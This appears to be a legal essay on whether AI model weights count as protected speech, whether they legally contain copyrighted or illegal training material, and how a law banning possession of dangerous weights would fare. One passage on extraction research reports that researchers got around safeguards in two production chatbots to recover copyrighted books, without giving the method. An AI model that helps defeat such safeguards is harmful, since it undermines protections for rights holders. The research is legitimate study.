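Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, distinguishes a program's instructions from the data it works on. He accepts that courts give instructions weaker protection, but he regards weights as data. He argues that a language model's weights encode a huge collection of other people's speech, and that developers decide what goes into it and how much each part counts. Copyright law protects the selection and arrangement of a compilation even if nobody owns the individual items, and the Supreme Court has long protected the judgement of newspaper editors. Paradis concludes that laws on creating or sharing language models should face strict scrutiny.

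He gives the example of two models, one trained only on Fox News transcripts and the other on transcripts from its liberal rival MSNBC, which would answer the same questions very differently. A much smaller model shows how training puts such a slant into the weights. Suppose it has a single weight, *w*, and can only finish the sentence "The tax is" with "fair" or "theft". It picks "fair" with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*w*). If the developer trains it on three articles, two that call the tax fair and one that calls it theft, training pushes *w* towards 0.69, which makes the probability of "fair" two in three. If two of the articles call the tax theft instead, *w* ends up near −0.69. The developer never types either number, but determines which one is in the file by choosing the articles.

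In a real model, no single weight represents an opinion, and developers sort billions of documents largely with automatic filters. But they still make choices about the training data, and the Chinese government evidently agrees. Paradis cites reports that Chinese officials audit models' training data as well as their answers, and that Chinese developers remove politically sensitive material before training.

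### Does *Moody* cover training a model?

Paradis relies heavily on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media companies remove and rank posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. The majority also explained that a company expresses itself when it compiles other people's posts into a feed according to its own standards. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) acknowledges that the Court didn't strictly need this explanation to decide the case, but points out that a majority joined it to guide the lower courts, so judges are unlikely to ignore it.

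The explanation applies less clearly to training. People who open a feed or an anthology see the posts or poems that someone selected, but people who use a language model read new sentences and usually never see the training documents. The developer's selection of those documents affects the sentences in much the same way that a journalist's reading affects an article.

The strength of the editorial argument also depends on what a law requires of the developer. Florida and Texas tried to override the companies' decisions about which posts to carry. A law requiring developers to delete virology papers from their training data would similarly interfere with their selection. A ban on distributing models that can help make pathogens would leave developers free to choose any training documents, so the editorial argument is weaker against it. Paradis could answer that banning an anthology also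 burdens its editor, whatever the government's reason. But an anthology can do harm only by persuading or informing a reader, whereas a model can write working malware for someone who learns nothing from it.

Developers also shape a model after choosing the data. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, discusses how Anthropic's employees write a "constitution" of values and use it to train Claude. He compares this with a 2023 Supreme Court decision that treated a designer's custom wedding websites as "pure speech". Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), argues that teaching values to a speaker doesn't make the speaker's words your own. If a mother teaches her daughter to be kind and the girl says she loves Aunt Jennifer, the mother hasn't said so, and may not even like Jennifer. Salib allows that rating a model's answers during training might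 itself be expressive, though he leans towards comparing it to a factory worker rejecting a faulty brake shoe.

Salib's comparison works well for most of what a model writes, but less well for the constitution's effect on the model as a whole. A company that trains a model to refuse certain requests has taken a position on those requests that users can see. But a law against sharing weights would not stop the company from holding that position, publishing the constitution or running the model on its own servers.

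### Unreadable files

One second of music on a CD is a list of 88,200 numbers (44,100 for each of two channels). Nobody thinks the government could ban the disc as freely as it bans lock picks just because people can't hear the music by reading the numbers. Paradis makes this point about electronic speech in general, almost all of which is unreadable until a machine decodes it. He concedes that a language model abstracts its source material far more than a music file does, but he finds nothing in existing law that makes the difference matter. The First Amendment also protects works without a clear meaning, such as instrumental music.

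He is right that unreadability can't decide the matter by itself. But his opponents can point to the decoded output. A CD player reproduces the performance that the musicians recorded, while a program that runs a language model produces an answer that depends on the user's question and that the developer may never have thought of, or may disagree with. Salib's example is that ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, although OpenAI's engineers probably know nothing about them. In this respect, weights are more like a piano than a recording, although the developer's choices make some outputs more likely than others.

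The argument that nobody writes weights has a similar weakness, because a developer who lets a machine calculate the weights could still be expressing something. A photographer doesn't set the colour of each pixel, and Barthold notes that Jackson Pollock didn't know where all his paint would land. Barthold also cites a 1995 case in which the Supreme Court protected the organisers of a parade even though they combined many voices without editing each one's message. But a photographer looks at the picture before deciding to show it, and no developer can review everything a model might produce. The developer therefore chooses only the model's general features, such as tone, values and breadth of knowledge.

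### Would interpretability research change the answer?

Salib and colleagues wrote in 2024 that leading experts had needed months and a lot of computing to begin unpacking one medium-sized model. Researchers have since made progress. In 2025 a team at Anthropic traced how a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, identified the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found a group of internal signals that represented Texas and led to "Austin". When they replaced those signals with ones for California, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento". The team reported that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

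The Anthropic team ran the model on particular sentences and studied the signals that passed through it, using a second network they had trained for this purpose. They did not read the weights file the way a programmer reads source code, and weights are still not a text, although they have become easier to investigate.

Better methods for studying weights would help a developer rebut the claim that nobody can learn anything from them. The judges in *Corley* treated object code as speech between programmers partly because a skilled person can learn from it. A researcher who posts a small model for colleagues to take apart could offer similar evidence. But being able to learn from something doesn't make it speech. In Orin Kerr's example, a person learns how a padlock works by taking it apart. The developer would also have to show that people exchange weights to communicate, but most people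 who download a model want to use it.

The same research could help the government. If examiners could locate the part of a model that stores its knowledge of pathogens, legislators could require developers to remove that part instead of banning the whole file. Courts are more likely to uphold a narrower law.

Interpretability might strengthen developers' free-speech claims more if it let them deliberately put a message into a model. In 2024 Anthropic briefly offered the public a version of Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in almost every answer, because engineers had turned up the model's internal signal for the bridge. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) argues that virtually none of what general models produce is protected speech, but accepts that protection becomes more likely the more closely a developer directs the model. A campaign group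 that trained a model to argue for its manifesto might therefore have a better free-speech claim than a laboratory with a far more capable general model.

### Source code, object code, data or an anthology?

Engineers normally store a model's weights in a separate file from the program that runs them, which supports Paradis's view that weights are data, but they could also write the weights into the program. For example, a step that multiplies two inputs by 0.5 and −0.2 and adds the results would work the same if a programmer typed "0.5 * a − 0.2 * b" into the source code, and the weights would then be part of the instructions. The program that runs a language model is also fairly short, and it can be the same for a model that writes sonnets and a model that writes malware, since the difference between them is in the weights. A court that cares what a program does, as the court in *Corley*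 did, therefore has little reason to care which file contains the weights.

People on the same side of the debate also disagree about what to call weights. Rozenshtein calls them instructions and Salib calls them a system's "code", while Atkinson and colleagues say that models are not code.

Scientific data is a harder comparison for Rozenshtein. A seismograph's raw output and a DNA sequence are just as unreadable as weights, and he accepts that weights are in a sense highly compressed training data. He answers that people mainly use weights to make a computer do something, not to describe the world. That is true, but some scientific data has both uses. Biologists can study a virus's published genome as a description of the virus, and a machine that makes DNA can use the same genome as instructions. Few people would say that a journal loses all First Amendment protection for printing it.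 A developer could argue that a weights file with both uses deserves at least the same treatment, and the government could answer that biologists read genomes far more often than anyone reads weights.

Paradis limits his argument to language models. He assumes that a model of protein folding, or of the board game Go, gets whatever protection scientific data gets, because its training material isn't speech. This is logical, but it could mean that a law on dangerous biological models faces strict scrutiny when applied to a chatbot and a milder test when applied to a specialised protein-design model, even if the specialised model is more dangerous. The line would also be hard to draw, since developers can train a single model on novels, computer code and protein sequences. A court could avoid sorting through the training data by asking how people use the model, as the Third Circuit now does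 with code. It might then find that the same language model is expressive when a novelist runs it and functional when a drug company does.

Object code seems to be the closest comparison to weights, because people rarely read either. The model developer has a slightly stronger case than the programmer, who can normally publish source code instead, because weights have no readable original. Under a ban on sharing weights, a developer could still publish the training program, a description of the data and a paper about the method. None of these would let a colleague examine the finished model, so researchers who study how models work would have no written substitute for the weights.

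### The right to run a model

Rozenshtein concedes that a restriction on weights might violate the rights of people who want to use the model, which matters for bans on possession. He compares this to video games, writing that the government couldn't ban the sale of a game, even if its object code isn't protected, because the ban would stop people from playing it. But he argues that most users reach models through the cloud and don't need the weights.

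That answer looks weaker after June 2026, when a letter from the Commerce Secretary led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for everybody the same night. People running downloaded models on their own machines could keep using them. A company that hosts a model can also refuse lawful questions or record who asked them, so someone with a sensitive question may have good reason to want a private copy.

Courts sometimes protect things that aren't speech because people need them to speak. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell almost entirely on a few large newspapers. Salib puts AI in this category, along with loudspeakers and theatres. Courts apply milder tests to restrictions on these tools than to restrictions on speech itself, partly because a speaker who loses one tool can usually find another. By that reasoning, the government could more easily defend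 a ban on a few unusually dangerous models than a ban on every capable model that people can run at home.

Barthold would give users much broader rights than this. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold argues that if Americans have a right to receive that propaganda, they also have a right to a chatbot's answers. He also relies on *Stanley v. Georgia*. He admits in a footnote that *Stanley* is partly about privacy in the home, but says this hardly matters because people should be able to use a language model privately at home. Barthold is writing about outputs, but someone who runs a model on a laptop needs the weights to get them.

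A 1959 Supreme Court decision could help websites that host models. The Court overturned a Los Angeles bookseller's conviction under a law that punished shops for stocking obscene books even if the owner didn't know what was in them. The justices reasoned that a bookseller who faced that risk would sell only the books he had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful ones. A site with thousands of models would have the same incentive if a law made it liable for dangerous files it didn't know about. The argument wouldn't protect a site that knew what it was hosting.

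The lawyer Preston Byrne goes further and argues that a person using a language model is both speaker and listener, because the model only continues a conversation that the user started. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes this view in *The Once And Future Fable #5* and doubts that it would hold up in practice. Mowshowitz predicts that if courts forbade the government to control how people use models, the government would try to stop people from training or obtaining powerful ones. A right to use a model would therefore be worth very little without some right to obtain one.

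### *Garcia* and the cases on outputs

The first prominent ruling on whether a chatbot's words are speech came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A teenage boy in Florida killed himself after talking to a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother sued the chatbot's maker, Character Technologies, which asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds.

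Judge Anne Conway refused in May 2025, writing that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech." According to the law firm Mintz (2025), she drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*. Barrett had asked, without answering, whether a person makes an expressive choice if a company lets a language model decide which posts are hateful and should come down. Conway did allow the company to rely on its users' First Amendment rights.

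In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, Lyons (2026) points out that Judge Conway said only that she was "not prepared" to call the output speech at that stage. The parties later settled, so she never gave a final answer, and a trial judge's decision wouldn't have bound other courts.

Lyons thinks many model outputs should count as speech. Courts protect recipes, instruction manuals and drug prices, and in 2011 the Supreme Court protected video games in which players help determine what happens. Lyons argues that courts have never required a human author. Atkinson and colleagues reply that no binding American decision has protected anything made without a person's significant, intentional involvement. They cite a 1983 case in which the owners of Blackie, a talking cat, claimed that the city of Augusta had infringed his right to free speech. The appeals court rejected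 the claim, in part because Blackie wasn't a person.

The two sides disagree most sharply about listeners. Atkinson and colleagues think that if a model's output isn't speech, users have little or no right to receive it. Salib also denies that outputs are protected speech, but he thinks listeners still have a protected interest in them, just as they do in the words of foreigners abroad who have no First Amendment rights. His position fits *Lamont* better. If the government blocks a chatbot's answer to a patient's question about a diagnosis, the patient loses the same information whether or not anyone meant to communicate it.

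Later rulings have mostly been about social media. Barthold complains that in 2025 the Ninth Circuit and a North Carolina court both treated Barrett's question as if she had answered it. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose held that the First Amendment protects a platform's decision to block a post but not its decision to recommend one, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which attacks the ruling. If other courts agreed, Paradis's argument would be weaker, because a recommendation at least shows a reader a particular post, while a developer who adds a document to the training data doesn't show it to anyone.

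Two more cases are pending. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, and in October 2026 she argued that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" technology, which Techdirt considers badly overbroad. That case could come closer to the question of weights because Minnesota is trying to ban a technology, while the widow is seeking damages over a particular conversation.

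If courts decide that a model's outputs aren't speech, the argument that its weights are speech becomes much weaker, because it would be strange to treat a file as an anthology if nothing readers get out of it counts as speech. A ruling that outputs are speech would help developers, but they would still have to show that a particular restriction on weights burdens speech. A city can enforce its fire code against a printing press, for example, even though the newspapers it prints are speech. The easiest way for developers to show a burden would be to point to the users who could no longer run the model.

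### Waiting for a test case

No court appears to have decided whether weights are speech. In late October 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) still described the question as unclear. The government lifted its controls on Fable 5 before a court could decide the question in the lawsuit over them. In August, a federal judge in California held that the government had violated Anthropic's First Amendment rights, but that ruling was about the Pentagon punishing the company for criticising it, not about the company's models (Tech Brew, *Anthropic fought the US government and won*).

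Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wants to bring the question to court. In June 2026, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he asked which facts would best show that the "creation, distribution, and *use*" of frontier AI are protected expression, and who outside the laboratories could sue. He thinks advocates need better arguments than "code is speech". He also believes that after a victory, the government could still regulate AI companies as organisations instead of regulating their models.

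Different litigants would probably have to challenge bans on creating, distributing and using weights. A company that sells access to a chatbot would spend most of its case arguing about the chatbot's outputs. A university laboratory that posts a small model for other researchers to study could show that people communicate by sharing weights. Defense Distributed lost in the Third Circuit because it hadn't given enough detail about how people communicate by sharing its gun files. A person charged with keeping a downloaded model at home wouldn't have published anything, so they would have to persuade a judge that running a model is a way of receiving ideas, as watching a film was in Stanley v. Georgia.

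## Do weights contain the material they were trained on?

A government may not need a new law against a weights file if the file contains something illegal. Selling copies of a novel without permission infringes copyright, whether the copies are on paper or in a compressed file. If the law treats a model's weights as containing the novel in the way a compressed file does, publishing the weights infringes too, and the copyright owner can sue under existing law. If the weights contain abuse images or secret documents, merely keeping the file could be a crime.

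### How researchers find training data in a model

A model's weights are too small to hold all of its training data. Fifteen trillion tokens, at about four characters each, come to 60 terabytes of text, more than 400 times the size of a 140-gigabyte weights file. But the weights have plenty of room for some of that text, since a whole book like *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* takes up less than half a megabyte.

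A model has "memorised" a text if its weights encode the text in some form. Researchers usually test for this through "extraction", or getting the model to reproduce the text. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) explains that a match has to be long enough to rule out coincidence. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompt also must not supply the words the researcher is looking for.

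Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They gave a model 50 tokens from a book, calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, and repeated this every ten characters through the book. The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it is tiny unless each token is very likely. It is about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰) if each token has a probability of 90%, and about 1 in 10²⁶ if each has a probability of 30%. They counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

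Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but there were exceptions. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books, but its memorised passages covered about 96% of the first Harry Potter book. When the researchers raised the threshold from 0.1% to 50%, the passages still covered 43% of the book. Starting from the book's first few words, the researchers got the model to write out almost the whole text. They could not recover even 0.4% of *Sandman Slim* from any model. Its author, Richard Kadrey, was suing Meta over the use of his books.

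These results are unlikely to be flukes. When the researchers ran the same test on a novel published after Llama's training, every passage except the copyright notice and some well-known quotations had a probability below a trillionth of the threshold.

The percentages are better read as minimums, because more context can recover more text. The researchers could recover about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of context, but nearly 80% with 800 tokens. Two honest experts may therefore give a court different answers about how much of a book is in the file.

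Companies that host models try to stop them from reproducing books, with mixed success. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering 95.8% of the same Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The researchers had to get around safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1 but not in Gemini or Grok. These were their best results, and most of their attempts on eleven books still in copyright recovered 10% or less.

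*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper, made a more dramatic but less reliable claim, reporting that up to 85–90% of some books could be recovered from fine-tuned models. Cooper objects that its method counted matches as short as five words, and that the prompts were detailed summaries of the passages, so a model could have rebuilt short phrases from words in the prompt. In 24 of the 243 tests, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no answer matched its passage for more than 20 words in a row. The paper also found some unbroken matches of hundreds of words, which Cooper accepts as genuine. He published his criticism because people planning copyright lawsuits had asked him about using the paper as evidence.

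Image generators also memorise training pictures, but researchers have found this less often. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data. Among these 175 million images, they found near-copies of only about a hundred training pictures.

### Munich: memorised songs are copies

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs and won in November 2025 (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025). OpenAI didn't dispute that it had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the lyrics. GEMA's lawyers turned off web search and asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were, and it gave recognisable versions of all nine.

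OpenAI argued that users can provoke almost any output. To prove it, the company wrote a thirteen-part riddle whose answers combined to form lines from two of the songs. The judges thought this helped GEMA, because the riddle had to supply the lyrics piece by piece, whereas GEMA's questions supplied little more than a title. This is a sensible way to decide what a file contains, because words that aren't in the prompt must have come from the model.

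The court then had to decide whether memorised lyrics are legally copies. European law gives authors control over reproduction "in any manner or form", and German courts treat any physical fixation of a work as a copy if people can perceive the work from it, directly or with a device. The judges compared the weights to an MP3 file, which discards much of the original recording but is still a copy, and to a type of JPEG that scatters a picture's information through the file. They held that GEMA didn't need to identify which weights stored a song's lyrics.

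OpenAI also relied on an exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them. The court accepted that the exception can cover assembling a training set, but held that it doesn't cover copies left in the finished model, because those copies don't serve further analysis.

Critics question both the theory and the evidence. Pinsent Masons reports that some copyright experts think a model stores only scattered information, which it assembles into a work when somebody enters a prompt. This doesn't distinguish weights from the scattered JPEG, unless the prompt contributes some of the content. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on a copyright blog, objects that the court relied on fragments as short as a 25-word chorus, which is below the 37 words that researchers normally require. But token probabilities are also relevant evidence, and Mondaq's *Munich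 court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that those of the memorised tokens were often close to 100%. If a 25-word chorus is about 34 tokens and each has a probability of 99%, the model will produce the whole chorus about 71% of the time, which is hard to explain as chance.

The same court extended its reasoning to music on 31 July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. GEMA's staff prompted the model with the lyrics, title and style of six well-known songs, but nothing about the melody or harmony. The case concerned only the music, so the prompts again left out the material in dispute. Munich Regional Court I (2026) held that the songs were "reproducibly contained" in the model. It ordered Suno not to store them in Germany as "parameters or other data structures".

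The evidence against Suno looks weaker in one respect, because GEMA entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 124 times for "Big in Japan", then chose the clearest example of each. GEMA said that other outputs infringed too. The number of attempts matters less than the likelihood of a match by chance, which GEMA could measure by running the same test on songs released after the model was trained.

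Neither judgment is final. OpenAI's appeal is pending before Munich's higher regional court, and the Suno ruling is also open to challenge, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026). The judges in the Suno case expressly said that not all models memorise their training data, according to the blog post *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?*

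If the rulings stand, they could affect people who only download a model. Suno kept its model on servers in Germany, and the court treated that storage as reproduction. A person in Berlin who saves an open-weight model with memorised lyrics also makes a copy in Germany. German law allows some private copying, but not from an obviously unlawful source, so whether the download is legal could depend on how well known the infringement was.

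### London: a model that stores no copies

A week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Stability had trained the model abroad, so Getty couldn't sue in Britain over the training. Getty instead argued under rules about infringing goods that Stability had "imported, possessed and dealt with" an infringing article, according to Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI*.

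The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 comes close to a possession ban, because a business can be liable for possessing an infringing copy if it knows or has reason to believe that it is one. Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible thing such as a model can be an "article". But she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and found that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025).

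Getty's argument differed from the one made in the Munich cases, so the ruling may not contradict them, although it seems to. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects of Gen AI* points out that Getty never claimed the model was or included a copy of its pictures. Getty argued that the model was still an infringing copy, because making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. The judge therefore didn't have to weigh evidence like GEMA's. A photographer who could get Stable Diffusion to reproduce a particular photograph might still win in England.

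Smith gave Getty permission to appeal because no British court had considered the question before. There appears to be no appeal ruling yet. A Getty win could be harsher for open-weight models than for hosted ones. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that the weights enter Britain only when somebody downloads them, so a company that keeps the model on foreign servers might escape liability. Getty's theory would also be much broader than GEMA's, because it depends on how the developer made the model and would apply even if nobody could recover a picture from it.

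### American courts

The American Copyright Act defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed "by any method now known or later developed" and from which people can perceive it, with a machine if necessary. This is about as broad as the European wording. Cooper and colleagues think a model that has memorised most of a book may qualify as a copy, but add that American judges had not been receptive to this idea when they wrote.

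In 2023 the judge in Kadrey v. Meta called it "nonsensical" to claim that the Llama models were themselves adaptations of the authors' books. The next year, a judge in San Francisco let artists pursue a similar claim about Stable Diffusion, without deciding whether it was true. In 2025 Judge William Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models kept compressed copies of books, but still held that the training was "fair use", an exception that allows some copying without permission. Ahmed and colleagues note that neither the authors who sued Anthropic nor those who sued Meta had shown that they could extract substantial parts of their books from the models.

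Anthropic doesn't publish its weights, so Alsup didn't have to consider what happens when a developer releases them publicly. Cooper and colleagues think fair use would be harder to establish in that case, because the model is the product and not just a step in producing new text. If the weights are a copy of a Harry Potter book, a million downloads could be a million infringing distributions. Statutory damages can reach $150,000 for each work, so the total would depend mainly on how many books the model had memorised.

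Developers may find it awkward to defend themselves against both possession bans and copyright claims. Paradis's argument that weights encode other people's speech could help a developer challenge a ban on First Amendment grounds, but a copyright owner could cite the same argument as an admission.

Even if weights are an infringing copy, American copyright law doesn't punish people for having them. The copyright owner's rights cover acts such as copying and distributing. Someone who downloads the weights makes a copy, and might infringe by doing so, but keeping them afterwards is not a separate infringement.

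### Orders to delete a model

However, section 503 of the Copyright Act lets a judge impound infringing copies while a case is pending and have them destroyed at the end. The section also covers printing plates, master recordings and other articles used to reproduce a work, so a copyright owner could argue that weights are like a printing plate without proving that they are a copy. A judge could refuse to order destruction, since the section makes it optional and most uses of a general-purpose model have nothing to do with the book. As in the DeCSS case, an order would also normally bind only the defendants, so the owner would have to find and sue the people who had already downloaded the file.

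The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, has also used settlements to get companies to delete models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and had kept photos after promising to delete them. Everalbum agreed to delete the photos, along with any models and algorithms it had developed using them. The FTC reached similar settlements in 2022 with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over data from children, and in 2023 with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face recognition in its shops.

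The FTC's order against Everalbum was based on the origin of its models, which Skala would call their Colour. The company had made them from improperly obtained data, and the FTC didn't have to show that anybody could recover a photo from them. But these cases were settled, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could have forced a company to delete a model after a contested trial. The companies also still controlled their models, unlike a developer that has released its weights.

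European data-protection law raises a question closer to the Munich one, which is whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that this depends on the model. Developers can treat a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting people's data from it, or of getting the data through ordinary queries, is insignificant, considering all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The regulator in Hamburg had taken a more permissive view a few months earlier, arguing that language models don't store personal data at all.

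The board also said that if a developer has processed data unlawfully, a regulator may order the training set or even the model erased, provided this is proportionate. This power is not a general ban on possession. EU data-protection law exempts purely personal or household activities, so it probably wouldn't apply to a hobbyist who keeps a model at home for private use.

### Abuse images in training data

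LAION-5B, a dataset that developers used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators, shows how it might matter in criminal law whether weights contain their training material. A German non-profit published the dataset in 2022 as a list of links and captions for about 5.85 billion images. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,000 entries that it suspected of linking to child abuse images, and outside experts confirmed about 1,000 of them. The non-profit withdrew the list, and in August 2024 it released a version with 2,236 of the links removed.

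The law treats the list, the pictures and the trained model differently. Somebody who had only the list possessed web addresses, which are not visual depictions. A developer who downloaded the pictures possessed the illegal ones, but would not have committed the federal possession offence without knowing about them. After the report, a developer who learned that its collection contained the images and kept them would have had a much weaker defence.

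The trained model is the hardest to classify. Training on an illegal image doesn't put a copy of it in the weights, so a prosecutor would have to show that the model had memorised that image. The confirmed illegal images made up about one in six million of the dataset, and models mostly memorise pictures that appear many times. Gathering proof would also be difficult, since federal law doesn't exempt researchers who test for such images.

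If investigators did recover such an image from a popular model, everybody with that version of the weights might possess the image. People who read about the discovery and kept the file could then have the knowledge that the crime requires. A court might be reluctant to accept this. The Munich case was a civil one, and the judges were applying a copyright rule that European lawmakers had deliberately made broad, whereas American courts generally resolve real doubts about what a criminal statute means in the defendant's favour.

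### Dangerous models with nothing illegal inside

Whether a model contains its training material is a poor basis for controlling dangerous models, because what a model has memorised is different from what it can do. Llama 3.1 70B contains almost all of a children's novel, but that doesn't make it more useful to a terrorist. Microsoft's Phi 4 shows that a useful general model doesn't have to contain whole books. Cooper and colleagues used it as a control because its developers had not trained it on complete copyrighted books. They recovered only famous quotations from the book they describe in most detail.

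Copyright protects the way an author expresses facts, not the facts themselves. A model trained on a thousand chemistry textbooks could explain in different words how to make a poison, without infringing the copyright in any of them. If it reproduced a page from one, the publisher could object under copyright law to the copying of the text, but not to the sharing of the information in it.

The remedies would not make a model less dangerous either. GEMA's members want payment, so OpenAI could make the stored lyrics lawful by buying a licence, without changing the weights. A developer could instead remove duplicate texts from the training data and train a new model that memorised less but was just as capable.

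Zhang and Henderson's "born secret" theory comes closer to covering dangerous abilities because it concerns information that users can retrieve in any wording, but it applies only to nuclear secrets. No comparable American statute restricts knowledge of how to break into computers, so a model that finds new software flaws could be very dangerous without containing anything illegal.

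## What an American ban on possessing weights would have to satisfy

Congress has never made it a crime to possess a model's weights, so the easiest way to find out what such a law would need is to write one:

> Whoever knowingly possesses the weights of an artificial intelligence model that the Secretary of Commerce has designated as dangerous shall be imprisoned for not more than five years.

Suppose the Secretary designates Heron, an imaginary open-weight model that can help people make biological weapons. Could the government convict a translator in Denver who has had Heron on her laptop for a year because it is good at Portuguese?

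### If weights are not speech

Even if the First Amendment doesn't apply, a criminal law must be clear enough for people to know what it forbids. The word "dangerous" is vague, but the translator doesn't have to interpret it, because she can check whether Heron is on the Secretary's list. The phrase "the weights of" a model is harder to apply, because people sometimes merge two models by averaging their weights. If a weight is 0.8 in Heron and 0.2 in a harmless model, it becomes 0.5 in the merged model. The merged file may contain none of Heron's numbers but keep much of its ability.

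The Senate's draft of the 2027 defence bill addresses this problem for military purchases by covering models substantially derived from a restricted one through fine-tuning, distillation, merging or storing the weights in fewer bits (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). A procurement officer who is unsure what "substantially" means can buy something else. Under a possession ban, a jury would have to decide whether a merged model that is one-tenth Heron is illegal, and a judge might find "substantially" too vague for a criminal law.

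The translator also needs fair notice that Heron is on the list. Publication in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, legally counts as notice to everyone, although hardly anyone reads it. But in 1957 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Virginia Lambert, who had broken a Los Angeles ordinance requiring people with felony convictions to register with the police. She had done nothing but live in the city and had no reason to suspect that she had to register. The translator's situation is similar, because the translator did nothing new on the day the Secretary listed Heron.

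The word "knowingly" might protect her, depending on what she has to know. She knows she has Heron, but she may not know that the Secretary designated it. In drug cases, a defendant who knows he has heroin is guilty even if he has never heard of the government's list of controlled substances. Courts are less willing to read a law that way if it would catch people who reasonably think they are doing nothing wrong. In 1994 the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove a man knew his rifle could fire automatically. A model that anyone could lawfully download last year is more like a rifle than heroin, so a court would probably require proof that she knew about the designation. Congress could avoid the argument by writing that requirement into the law.

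Congress also needs a constitutional power to pass the statute, most obviously its power to regulate interstate commerce. In 1995 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on having a gun near a school, partly because possessing a gun is not commerce. Ten years later it let Congress ban cannabis that patients grew at home for their own use, because home-grown cannabis could undermine federal control of the national market. A ban on weights looks more like the cannabis law, especially if Congress also banned supplying them. A hobbyist who trained a model at home and never shared it would have the best objection, but would probably still lose. A state legislature wouldn't need the commerce power to pass a ban.

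### Letting an agency write the list

The statute leaves the most important decision to the Secretary. Congress can delegate decisions like this only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The word "dangerous" gives little guidance, though the Supreme Court hasn't struck down a law for lacking such a principle since 1935.

The best precedent is *Touby v. United States* (1991), another drug case. A couple convicted over a designer drug called Euphoria challenged the Attorney General's power to ban it by temporary order. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld that power. Congress had required the Attorney General to consider factors including the drug's history of abuse and the risk to public health, and to find that the order was necessary to avoid an imminent hazard. The Court left open whether Congress must give more specific guidance when an agency's decision creates a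 crime. A law on weights should therefore specify the kind of danger and how the Secretary must measure it.

Mark and Scher are more concerned about the "major questions" doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. They conclude that no agency currently has the power to restrict the release of weights. President Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, which they say is meant to secure supplies for national defence, not to restrict access to them. An explicit statute would solve most of this problem.

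The agency would still be slow. By Mark and Scher's figures, the White House can take 90 days to review a proposed rule, the public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review can take another 90. That could come to 240 days, not counting drafting, and people could keep downloading Heron throughout. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from these steps. This would help, but an agency that hurries has less time to collect evidence, and courts can overturn a decision it can't justify.

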